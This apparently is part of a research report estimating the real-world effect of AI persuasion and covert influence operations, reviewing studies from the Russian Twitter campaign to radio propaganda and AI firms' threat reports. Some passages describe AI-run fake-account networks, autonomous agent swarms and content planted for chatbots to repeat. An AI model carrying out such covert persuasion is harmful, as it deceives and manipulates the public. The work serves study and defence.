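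The forum is also a very favourable place for a persuader. Posters have just written out their opinion and asked strangers to challenge it, and the rules require them to be open to changing their view and to start replying within three hours. So the AI didn't have to find an audience, raise the subject or overcome a refusal to listen, all of which an operator would have to do when sending the same arguments to random Reddit users.

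Unlike participants in paid surveys, the posters didn't know they were being studied, so they had no researcher to please. The experiment therefore adds evidence that AI arguments can change people's stated views outside a survey. But it gives no estimate of the field discount, because a delta can't be converted into points on an attitude scale and the researchers didn't test the same comments in a survey. They also didn't check whether the changes lasted.

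The lack of consent kept the full results from being published. Posters had not agreed to take part in research or to let an AI infer their traits, and the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. The university's ethics commission had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The researchers told the moderators only after collecting the data, and the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and filed a complaint. Reddit condemned the experiment and threatened legal action, and the university formally warned the lead researcher. The researchers then agreed not to publish, so their results are available only in a short summary that has not been peer reviewed, and other researchers can't check the data.

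Field research doesn't require this kind of deception. The voters in the canvassing experiments had agreed to answer surveys, and the Fox viewers had agreed to change what they watched. As of late November 2026, however, no field experiment with consenting participants seems to have measured how much an AI persuader changes political opinions outside a research session. The advertising tests by Chen and colleagues measured only who replied.

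### Choosing a field discount

The available ratios run from about 5 to 63 per cent, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Comparison | Second effect as a share of the first | What else lowers the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge from a survey and from the news | 63% | Some "exposed" people missed the story |
| Beliefs from a survey and from the news | 19% | Some "exposed" people missed the story |
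| Newspaper stories in a laboratory and at home | 5% | Many people may not have read the paper, and effects had time to fade |
| Nudges in academic and government trials | 16% | Selective publication and different nudges |

Only the first two rows come close to meeting the definition of a field discount, and their margins of error include 100 per cent, which would mean no discount. For candidate choice shortly before a US general election, the right figure could be near 0 per cent, because ordinary campaign contact has so little effect then.

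Using the last two rows could make a forecast much too low. The population formula already accounts for exposure and retention, so also applying the 5 per cent would count the unread newspapers and the fading of the effect twice. Using the 16 per cent would correct a large AI experiment for a publication bias it probably doesn't have.

Even a precise estimate of how much the effects of news reports shrink between survey and field might not apply to chatbots. People who reply to a chatbot are probably more attentive than people with the television on in the background, but outside a survey no researcher vouches for the chatbot's neutrality. The shrinkage will also vary by issue, because opponents have more to say about a presidential candidate than about an obscure ballot measure.

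The choice of discount matters less when few people engage. Suppose 1.2 per cent of the people a campaign texts have a conversation that would move them 13.9 points in a survey. If the effect in the field is 19 per cent of the survey effect, the average shift among everyone texted is about 0.03 points. If it is 63 per cent, the average shift is about 0.1 points, and if the two effects are equal, it is about 0.17 points.

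## Who sees covert influence campaigns

In those examples, the campaign chooses whom to text from a list of phone numbers. An influence operation usually posts under false names on social media and has much less control over who sees its posts. The best-studied case is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as ordinary Americans online before the 2016 US presidential election. On Twitter, its posts went mostly to a small group of people, and strong supporters of the party it favoured saw far more of them than anyone else.

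### The Russian campaign on Twitter

Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian posts over two years. A total like this doesn't show how often each person saw the posts or what they already believed.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, answered both questions for Twitter by linking a survey to people's feeds. The 1,496 American participants shared their account names and answered political questions several times between April 2016 and the election. The researchers collected everything posted or retweeted over eight months by the accounts each participant followed, about 1.2 billion posts, and searched it for posts from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

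This method can't show which posts people read, so it measures only potential exposure. By this measure, 63 per cent of participants had at least one Russian post in their feed. But 1 per cent of participants, or about 15 people, accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures, and 10 per cent of participants accounted for 98 per cent.

The figures imply that the feeds contained about 677,000 Russian posts. Over eight months, the 15 most exposed people would have had about 32,000 each, or well over 100 a day, while the least exposed 90 per cent would have averaged about ten. Exposure to ordinary political content was less uneven. The top 1 per cent accounted for 24 per cent of exposures to news media posts and 37 per cent of exposures to politicians' posts.

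Posts from politicians and national news organisations also far outnumbered the Russian posts. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news organisations. The median participant's feed contained no Russian posts in any week of that month.

Eady and colleagues found that participants who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. There was no similar peak among strong Democrats, so the posts mostly missed the people a campaign would need to reach to discourage Hillary Clinton's supporters from voting.

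### What the null results can rule out

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian posts and changes in people's positions on issues, their view of how far apart the candidates were, or their vote. For 17 of the 18 attitude measures, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be five points, which would exclude a shift close to the 13.9 points in the AI experiments but not a shift of two points.

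For votes, the researchers compared participants' predicted choices given the Russian posts in their feeds with their predicted choices given no exposure. Exposure was associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in voting for Trump (90 per cent interval −1.15 to 0.78). The paper compares the top of this range with Trump's winning margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, which it calls his closest, but he won Michigan by only about 0.2 points.

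The comparison also has to account for Twitter's reach, since only about a fifth of American adults used it. If the posts switched 0.78 per cent of Twitter users from Clinton to Trump, that would be about 0.16 per cent of all voters. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so Trump's margin would grow by about 0.33 percentage points. That could have decided Michigan, but not Wisconsin or Pennsylvania, and Clinton needed all three to win. So the Twitter posts alone probably didn't decide the election, assuming people in those states saw as many of them as people elsewhere and reacted in the same way.

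Nobody randomly assigned people to see the posts, so the study can't firmly establish cause and effect. Strong Republicans, who saw the most posts, had little room to move towards Trump and more room to move away from him, which could have hidden a small effect. The study also provides little evidence of how undecided voters would have reacted if they had seen as many posts. It covers only one platform, leaving out Facebook and the hacked emails that the news media reported on.

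The earlier *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) also found no effect, but its evidence is weaker. It reused surveys from the experiment in which Republicans and Democrats followed a bot from the other side. The 1,239 participants answered questions in October and November 2017, and Twitter gave the researchers data that identified the Russian accounts. Only 44 participants interacted with one of these accounts for the first time between the two surveys. Compared with 1,106 people who hadn't interacted with any, they showed no significant difference on six measures, including feelings about the other party and political ideology.

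With 44 people in one group, a simple comparison can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is around five times the effect of deep canvassing. A second analysis covered February 2016 to April 2018 and included 213 people who had interacted with the accounts, so it could detect effects about half that size. But its only outcome was a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, and a few tweets are unlikely to change how people describe their political outlook.

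Bail and colleagues also couldn't see retweets of Russian posts, because Twitter had deleted them along with the originals. Some people in the comparison group had probably seen Russian posts, so any effect would look smaller. The researchers expected this to matter little because people mentioned the Russian accounts more often than they retweeted them, but by election day in 2016, retweets accounted for 75 to 80 per cent of the exposure that Eady and colleagues measured. By late 2017, Twitter had also suspended many of the accounts, and the number active on a typical day had fallen from about 300 to 100.

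Some evidence suggests that the Russian accounts may have influenced users. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper in which users changed how often they tweeted, and the tone of their tweets, after the accounts contacted them. The working paper describes these changes as correlational. The accounts may instead have sought out people who were already becoming more active.

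### Why the audience already agrees

Most people whose feeds contained Russian posts got them through retweets by ordinary people they followed, not by following a Russian account themselves. In the study by Bail and colleagues, the strongest predictor of interacting with a Russian account was how many of the political accounts a person followed leaned towards their own party.

Sharing can quickly produce a one-sided audience. In an invented example, 50 supporters and 50 opponents of a candidate see a post that favours the candidate. One in ten supporters shares it, compared with one in a hundred opponents. Each share reaches 20 people, 16 of whom are on the sharer's side. The next audience has about 82 supporters and 28 opponents, so supporters have gone from 50 to about 75 per cent of the audience after one round of sharing.

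Platforms can add to this by ranking posts according to how likely each user is to engage with them. If supporters like a post, the software will tend to show it to people with similar habits. But angry replies also count as engagement, so ranking can also show a provocative post to opponents. Eady and colleagues collected what participants' contacts posted but not the order in which Twitter displayed it, so they couldn't measure how much ranking contributed.

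Operators also look for people who are likely to agree. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a China-linked group that used fake American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who already criticised the United States. A sympathetic community is easier to join than a hostile one, and it gives operators likes and shares to report to their superiors. But if operators want to change minds, most of the exposure is wasted, like most of the conversations in the invented campaign.

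### Grading how far an operation spreads

Investigators rarely have data like those of Eady and colleagues. They more often grade an operation on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, published the scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020. Its six categories are based on whether an operation's content has spread beyond where it started. The last column shows where OpenAI placed some of the operations it reported in 2026.

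| Category | How far the content has spread | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Two China-linked groups posting about US technology policy |
| 2 | Several platforms, or several communities on one platform | – |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | A Russian-run "Israeli" think tank (lower end of the category) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | "Bogus Bylines", from Iran |
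| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | "Dark Clark", from Russia |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | – |

The scale is useful because investigators can apply it while an operation is still running, using mostly public evidence. But it doesn't measure audience size or persuasion. A post that a million people see on one platform can score lower than a little-read story in a small newspaper. The category numbers only show rank, so Category 4 doesn't mean twice the spread of Category 2.

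### A propaganda site that adopted AI

AI could change who sees an influence operation, or just let its operators produce more. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Generative propaganda*, using the case of DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, the site mostly copied articles from other outlets. Its operators then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. The researchers could date the change because some articles included text from the model about how it had produced them. Other text left in by mistake revealed instructions to criticise US support for Ukraine and to favour Republicans. The operators also had AI score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

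The researchers collected 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published about 2.4 times as many articles a day as in an earlier, busy period. The researchers used that period for comparison because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch. The articles also covered a wider range of subjects. The paper's measure of variety rose by about 55 per cent, from 0.29 to 0.45, though the researchers call this almost double.

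To check whether the change had lowered the articles' quality, researchers had 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after it. Both sets made readers agree more with the articles' claims, with no significant difference between them. Readers of the two sets also found the site about equally credible. However, the participants were assigned the articles and did not come across them on their own.

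Wack and colleagues have no figures for the site's readership, but they cite a BBC investigation of a false story the site helped to spread, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated the story, including members of the US Congress. The rewritten articles probably helped by making the site look like a real newspaper, but the story may have spread mainly because prominent people repeated it.

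Morgan Wack said in an interview for *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) that the results concern one campaign and don't apply to others run in different contexts. The site's staff, budget or something else may also have changed when it adopted AI.

### What AI companies report

Companies that make chatbots can sometimes see operators preparing their material, and several publish reports on accounts they have banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some AI-written posts from a Russia-linked network received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI concluded that the main difference was probably the popularity of the accounts that posted them. This fits the data from 2016, when 1 per cent of the Russian accounts supplied 89 per cent of the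 Russian posts in participants' feeds.

Several of the operations OpenAI exposed later that year had small audiences. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation*, a group that tried to stir up opposition to American data centres achieved practically nothing. The fake Israeli think tank's Telegram channels each had 10,000 to 20,000 followers, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that individual posts drew few views.

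The two operations described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) spread further. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the Iranian one placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets under seven invented bylines. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that the operation also generated social media comments, but that OpenAI found little evidence they attracted much engagement.

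The Russian operation, Dark Clark, was the first that OpenAI had placed in Category 5. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes how part of it worked:

1. The operators posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded some schools to hold activities about Ukraine. These featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews.
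2. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event had taken place.
3. A Polish outlet reported on the event too.
4. A Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

AI wasn't essential to any of these steps. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work. The chain ended with people in Poland who had never encountered a Russian account, so a study of exposure to such accounts would have missed these people.

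The other companies' reports contain less information about audiences. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral. Google's January 2025 report on misuse of Gemini describes operators using it for research, translation and drafting, but these uses don't show who saw the results.

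Each company sees only what happens on its own systems. In one case from February 2026, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an operation against Japan's prime minister. The user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports also described other AI models, hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI learned this only because the user kept using ChatGPT for editing.

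Operators' claims about their success are unreliable too. CNA reports that the people behind Dark Clark asked ChatGPT to help find events they could take credit for, even ones they had played no part in.

Companies also decide which cases to publish and may prefer striking ones, which would make operations look more effective than they are. But a careful operator who runs a model on a private computer may never appear in these reports, so the operations they describe may be less effective than average. OpenAI has commercial interests in some of the debates it reports on, including the one about data centres, although it gave that operation its lowest rating for spread. The reports are good evidence that many operations fail to find an audience, but they can't be used to estimate what share of all operations fail.

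### Whether AI can remove the limit on exposure

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that making misinformation cheaper to produce will have little effect on what people see. People who want misinformation can already find plenty of it, and everyone else has limited attention and mostly uses mainstream sources. On this view, an operator's main difficulty is reaching people, and AI that writes text does little to make that easier. A later review, *Don't panic yet*, finds that AI didn't have the large effects on the 2024 elections that some people had predicted, and gives the difficulty of reaching target audiences as one reason.

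They also calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content before the balance tipped towards misinformation. That is a good reason to doubt that falsehoods will swamp the news, but an operation can succeed without doing that. It needs to change only a few votes in the right places to affect a close election. Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media.

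*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* also predicts limited effects on public opinion. It argues that the greater danger is that AI could let groups with few staff or little money produce propaganda on a scale they couldn't before. The DC Weekly case supports the claim about production.

Others expect AI to help operators get past the exposure limit, for example through swarms of AI agents, which are programs that can plan and act with little supervision. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Daniel Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues describe agents that keep consistent identities, join online communities and adjust their messages based on how people respond. Acting together, they could make an unpopular opinion look widely shared. They would not need strangers to retweet them, because they would already belong to the networks through which posts spread.

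Repetition could also help covert campaigns. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* discusses campaigns that post the same message from many accounts because people tend to believe a claim more when it is repeated. AI can reword each copy, which should make the coordination harder to notice.

The 100 accounts that Anthropic found are the closest documented case, since Claude decided when they should comment, like or share, and what they should write. They interacted with tens of thousands of accounts, which shows that such a network can make contact with real people, but not how many people read the comments or what they already believed. A larger swarm could also spend much of its time talking to its own members or to people who already agree.

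According to KJZZ, OpenAI found that campaigns aimed at established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. A news story can reach people who would never join the operator's preferred communities. If 1 per cent of the news posts in the 2016 feeds had repeated a planted claim, the average participant would have had about one such post a day. That is a quarter of the average for Russian posts, but the planted claims would have been spread over far more people.

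However, the evidence for this route consists of articles, shares and politicians' comments, not counts of readers. According to OpenAI, quoted in Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*, the outlets that published the Iranian articles were small or medium-sized, so a hundred articles may not have reached a large audience. The route also depends on journalists failing to check a source, which was possible long before AI.

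An operator might also plant material for chatbots to repeat. The fake local newspapers found before the 2026 midterms seemed designed for this. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about false claims from Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, and reported that they repeated the claims in 33 per cent of answers. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found that about 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation. They argued that chatbots cite such sites mostly when there is little reliable coverage of the question.

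Both figures measure how chatbots answer researchers' questions. The effect on the public depends on how many people ask something similar. Based on the Pew figure, about 21 million Americans have used AI for election information. If one in a thousand of them (an invented figure) asked about a planted story and 5 per cent of the answers repeated it, about 1,050 people would see it. Far more people would see a planted story on a subject that many people ask about, but those subjects usually have plenty of reliable coverage for the chatbot to use instead.

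*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* warns that a government that controls the developer of a popular chatbot could build its preferred account of events into the chatbot. Every user who asked about those events could then receive that account, without the government having to plant content anywhere.

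## How propaganda affects audiences that do not already agree

A government that built its own account of events into a popular chatbot would reach users who reject that account as well as users who share it. Broadcast propaganda can similarly reach everyone in range of a transmitter, whatever they think. Reception depends partly on hills and distance, so researchers can compare people who could receive propaganda with similar people who couldn't. Two studies that did this found that propaganda persuaded audiences already sympathetic to it, but either had no effect on unsympathetic audiences or moved them in the opposite direction.

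By contrast, experiments in which Americans read foreign propaganda found large shifts in opinion among supporters of both main parties. The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the experiments provide little information about what readers believed beforehand.

### Using reception in place of random assignment

Comparing viewers with non-viewers would be misleading, since people who like a government's message are more likely to watch its channel. Researchers instead compare places where the signal is strong with places where it is weak, whether or not the people there watch:

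1. They estimate the signal strength in each place from the location and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between.
2. They check that people in places with a stronger signal really do watch or listen more.
3. They compare votes or other behaviour in places with strong and weak signals, adjusting for anything that might affect both, such as distance from a large city.
4. They repeat the comparison for an outcome the broadcasts can't have changed, such as an earlier election. A difference there would suggest that the places weren't comparable to begin with.
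5. They divide the places or people by prior attitude and estimate the effect for each group.

The last step usually takes the form of a regression:

$$y_i=a+b\,S_i+c\,(S_i\times P_i)+d\,P_i+\text{controls}_i+\text{error}_i$$

For place $i$, $y_i$ is the outcome, $S_i$ is the signal strength, and $P_i$ is 1 if the place was already sympathetic to the broadcaster and 0 if it wasn't. An extra unit of signal changes the outcome by $b$ in unsympathetic places and by $b+c$ in sympathetic ones. The broadcasts had little or no effect in unsympathetic places if $b$ is close to zero, and backfired there if $b$ is negative.

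The method assumes that, after the adjustments, signal strength is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. This would fail if, for example, villages with weak reception were also poorer in ways the researchers hadn't measured. The method also assumes that the signal matters only through the broadcasts, and that people without reception don't hear about the programmes from relatives who have it. Even if these assumptions hold, prior attitudes are not randomly assigned. A sympathetic town may differ from an unsympathetic one in income or education, and that could be why it responds differently.

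People in range of a transmitter still choose whether to tune in, so the method measures the effect of being able to receive the broadcasts. This corresponds to exposure multiplied by the effect among the exposed ($x_g\tau_g$ in the population formula). If the result for opponents is zero, they may have either watched without being persuaded or not watched.

### Russian television in Ukraine

*Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) studied Ukraine's 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections. President Yanukovych had recently abandoned office, Russia had annexed Crimea, and a Russian-backed separatist conflict was developing in the east. Russian analogue television signals crossed the border, and because of local geography, some Ukrainian settlements received them clearly while neighbouring settlements couldn't receive them at all.

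The researchers combined election results from precincts with survey data on what people watched, what they thought and how they voted. They measured prior attitudes by past support for pro-Russian candidates. Russian television was more likely to sway people who already leaned towards Russia. People who leaned against Russia either didn't respond or became less likely to support the pro-Russian side.

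Russian television increased the overall vote for politicians opposed to Ukraine's new government because the border area had long favoured pro-Russian candidates. In an invented example, sympathetic voters move 5 points towards the broadcaster and opponents move 5 points away. If 60 per cent of voters are sympathetic, the average shift is 1 point towards the broadcaster, but if only 40 per cent are, it is 1 point away. In both cases the gap between the two groups grows by 10 points, which fits the researchers' conclusion that the broadcasts increased polarisation.

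According to Peisakhin and Rozenas, survey data show that the broadcasts changed attitudes, so the rise in pro-Russian votes did not come only from higher turnout among Russia's existing supporters.

It is less clear how often opponents moved away from the Russian position. Hromadske's *This Is What Russian Propaganda Really Does To People* (2015) reports Peisakhin's early view that biased coverage tends to push pro-European viewers further from it. Peisakhin and Rozenas also stress this backfire effect in their press article, *When does Russian propaganda work — and when does it backfire?* In their 2018 summary for the journal, they more cautiously write that some opponents may not have been affected. The summary deserves more weight because it describes the finished study.

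### Radio in Germany

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) has an unusual advantage because the broadcasts it studies changed political sides. German radio was deliberately apolitical until 1929. It then favoured the governments of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy at the time, and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took control of radio. Hitler, who had never had access to it before, spoke on air 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

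Radio reduced the Nazi vote before 1933 and raised it afterwards, as we would expect if its effect depended on what was broadcast. The Nazis won 18.2 per cent of the vote in September 1930, and Adena and colleagues estimate that they would have won 22.3 per cent without radio. In March 1933 they won 43.9 per cent, compared with an estimated 41.0 per cent had radio been switched off in January. It is hard to think of another difference between places with good and bad reception that would have lowered the Nazi vote in one election and raised it in the other.

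Broadcasters had put the transmitters where they would reach the most people. Adena and colleagues therefore adjusted for population, distance from the nearest large city and votes cast in 1924, among other things. They also ran 120 tests of whether signal strength predicted election results from before radio became political. Four were significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than the six or so expected by chance.

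To study prior attitudes, they looked at the period after the Nazis had consolidated power. They mainly measured how many Jews were deported from each city before 1942, which depended largely on denunciations by other residents, and how many anti-Semitic letters were sent to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper. In the average city, a signal one standard deviation stronger increased deportations by 21 per cent and letters by 22 per cent.

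Radio's effect varied widely between cities. The researchers measured local anti-Semitism partly by whether a city had attacked its Jewish community during the Black Death of 1348–50. In cities that had, radio's effect was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In cities that had a Jewish community but didn't attack it, the stronger signal reduced deportations by 28 per cent and letters by 45 per cent.

Adena and colleagues conclude that the broadcasts affected denunciations at least partly by persuading some listeners and turning others against the message. If the broadcasts had only signalled that denunciations were now acceptable, they shouldn't have reduced them anywhere, but denunciations fell in some places. Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who recognised the broadcasts as false thought worse of the regime for airing them.

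This kind of backlash is compatible with careful reasoning. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the government is dangerous. The listener also thinks a dangerous government would broadcast such lies 80 per cent of the time, and a harmless one 20 per cent. After hearing the lies, the listener should put the chance of danger at 80 per cent. The updating model described earlier can't produce this result because it only follows what people believe about the message's subject, not what the message reveals about its source. (The numbers here are invented.)

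The evidence for a reversal is weaker than the evidence that radio worked better in sympathetic places. When Adena and colleagues measured prior attitudes by the 1924 vote for an extreme nationalist party, radio again had more effect where that party did well. But in the quarter of places where the party did worst, they typically found no effect rather than a negative one. The reversal in deportations and letters therefore depends on using the medieval measure. It is also based on small numbers, as the average city sent fewer than two letters in four years.

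The data also don't show who in these cities changed. People in a city without a medieval massacre did not necessarily oppose anti-Semitism six centuries later. Some Jews may have heard the threats on the radio and fled in time. That would have reduced deportations, but it wouldn't explain why there were fewer letters.

### Americans who had to read it

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested articles from real covert campaigns on 8,221 American adults in December 2021 (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024). They took six articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or researchers had traced to campaigns probably aligned with Iran or Russia. They then had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write three new articles on each topic. Each prompt included a sentence or two from the original article and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style.

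The researchers summarised each original article in one sentence, such as "Saudi Arabia committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall". Each participant rated four of these claims without reading anything about them, then read articles on the other two topics and rated those claims. The ratings given without an article served as the control.

| What participants had read on the topic | Agreed with the claim |
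|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, leaving out two that didn't make the claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from instructions edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| The most persuasive GPT-3 article on each topic, from edited instructions | 52.7% |

The last figure is probably too high, because the researchers picked the most persuasive articles using the same answers they used to measure persuasion, and some articles ranked high by chance. The comparison between AI and human writers is also out of date, since far more capable models replaced GPT-3 long ago. But the effect of the original propaganda, a rise of 23 percentage points, doesn't depend on any model. Goldstein told Micah Hanks of the news site The Debrief that people shouldn't assume a campaign is effective just because it uses AI.

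The rise in agreement is a change in the share of people who agreed, while the AI effects of around ten points described earlier are average changes on a 100-point scale, so the larger figure does not necessarily mean a larger effect. The answers ran from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (100) in steps of 25. If 23 per cent of people moved one step, from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree", and nobody else moved, the average would rise by less than 6 points.

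Goldstein and colleagues found that the articles' effect differed little by party or ideology. This is good evidence that the articles could persuade both Democrats and Republicans, but weaker evidence that they could persuade people who already disagreed with the claims. Nobody rated a claim before reading about it, so the results don't show which readers would have rejected it and which had never considered it. On questions such as whether Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria, many readers of both parties probably had no firm view.

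Participants also did not learn until the end that the articles came from propaganda sources. Even so, only 38.7 per cent of those who read the originals found them trustworthy, while 47.4 per cent agreed with the claims. Some readers must therefore have accepted a claim without trusting the article, or have agreed with it already.

### When people know the source

Propaganda seems able to persuade people even when they know its source. In *Questioning More*, Carter and Carter (2021) studied how RT, a media outlet founded by the Russian government, affects Americans. Those exposed to RT were 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to support the United States withdrawing from its role as a cooperative global leader. The effect appeared in both parties and persisted when the researchers disclosed that the Russian government finances RT.

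But RT didn't change Americans' views of domestic politics or of the Russian government. Carter and Carter argue that people are easier to influence on foreign affairs than on conditions in their own country, which would explain why RT changed opinions on the first but not the second. People can check claims about domestic conditions against their own lives, and they have usually heard more about domestic politics.

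Chapman and Gerber (2019) found that people in Kyrgyzstan who often watched Russian television were less likely to view the United States positively and more likely to blame the West for the conflict in Ukraine. But their opinions of Russia's social protections for its residents were no different from other people's. Many Kyrgyzstanis have worked in Russia or know someone who has, so they had better information about these protections than television could give them.

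This result compares frequent viewers with other people, so those who already sympathised with Russia may have watched more. But sympathisers would presumably also have thought better of Russia's social protections, and frequent viewers didn't. The contrast between the topics is therefore more convincing than either result alone.

Chinese state media can also persuade foreign audiences. In an experiment in 19 countries, Daniel Mattingly and colleagues found that its videos made viewers more favourable to China's political and economic model. Most viewers probably had no settled opinion on how that model compares with others, so they would have been closer to indifferent than opposed.

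### Why the results differ

Prior attitudes explain much of the difference between the experiments and the broadcasting studies. In the updating model, people move furthest when they are unsure and have no particular reason to distrust the source. An American reading an unlabelled article about Syrian oil fits that description. A Ukrainian voter in 2014 was hearing about a conflict in their own country from one of the governments involved, and already had a firmer opinion and a strong reason to trust or distrust the channel.

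But familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Wack and colleagues showed Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, which had already been heavily reported, and the articles still raised agreement. Perhaps readers knew about the war but not about the particular claims. In the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, opponents also moved slightly towards the chatbot's candidate, even though Donald Trump was already very familiar to voters.

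These participants had all agreed to take part and had to read or answer the message, whereas Ukrainians could change the channel, and Germans could turn the radio off or never buy one. The outcomes also differed. Agreeing with a sentence a few minutes after reading an argument for it requires much less of a person than changing a vote or denouncing a neighbour.

Most plausibly, forced exposure to an unfamiliar claim can persuade indifferent people, even when the claim comes from a foreign government. Partisan broadcasting about a conflict people already know well mainly persuades those who are sympathetic. No study of propaganda seems to have varied familiarity and forced exposure separately, so we can't say how much each contributes.

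### Not watching, not believing and moving the other way

People described as opposing a broadcaster may not watch it, may watch but not believe it, or may shift their opinions in the opposite direction. Finding more ways to reach people who don't watch could win some of them over, but reaching more people who don't believe the message wastes money, and reaching more people who shift the other way loses support. Researchers can easily confuse these responses because each research method detects only some of them.

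| Response | Result in a forced-exposure experiment | Result in a signal-strength study |
|---|---|---|
| Not watching | Hidden, since everyone sees the message | No effect |
| Watching but not believing | No effect | No effect |
| Moving the other way | Negative effect | Negative effect |

There is fairly strong evidence that unsympathetic audiences see less propaganda. In a survey described in Kyiv Post's *Russian television not so prevalent in eastern Ukraine, study finds*, 20 per cent of people in eastern Ukraine watched Russian political programmes at least monthly, compared with 7.8 per cent in the west. Some of this gap may reflect language or TV reception rather than opinion. But Eady and colleagues found an even larger gap between strong Republicans and Democrats in exposure to Russian posts on Twitter.

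People are less likely to avoid a broadcaster they disagree with if it also offers something they want. In Germany, people at first listened to the radio mainly for sport, entertainment and culture, and political news was a small part of the schedule. Radio could therefore reach people who would never have gone to a political meeting.

Surveys provide good evidence that many people distrust foreign propaganda, but weaker evidence that distrust protects them from its influence. openDemocracy reports that 30 per cent of Ukrainian adults outside Crimea trusted Pervyy Kanal, a leading Russian channel, at least somewhat, compared with 66 per cent of ethnic Russians in Ukraine. So the people Russia most needed to win over were the least likely to trust the channel.

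However, telling Americans who funded RT didn't remove its effect on them. People may distrust an outlet and still accept a particular claim from it, especially if they know nothing that contradicts the claim. To show that disbelief made propaganda ineffective, researchers would have to find opponents who watched it and didn't change their views. The Ukrainian summary doesn't separate these viewers from opponents who never watched.

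Backlash, in which people move away from the message's position, has the least consistent support. Two examples come from real broadcasting, among Ukrainian voters and in German cities, and a third comes from the Republicans in Christopher Bail's Twitter experiment. Most survey experiments designed to provoke backlash have found none. Perhaps backlash requires a source people already consider hostile, but three cases are too few to tell. When an audience opposes a broadcaster it knows and distrusts, a forecaster would do better to start from an effect near zero than to assume a large shift in either direction.

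## How to test influence capability when audiences and exposure vary

To forecast influence on friendly, indifferent and hostile audiences separately, a forecaster needs test results for each audience and a rough estimate of how many people in each would start a conversation with the model. AI developers' published persuasion tests sometimes separate audiences. But participants in these tests have to talk to the model, so the results can't show how many people would choose to.

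### What developers and regulators assess

Large AI developers publish frameworks describing which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, models' ability to act autonomously, and biological, nuclear and similar weapons. It graded each risk from low to critical.

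Chen and colleagues criticised how OpenAI graded persuasion, reporting that it rated its o1 model a medium risk mainly because people judged the model's messages to be persuasive. Such judgements rarely match how much messages change people's views, so the rating could have been much too high or much too low.

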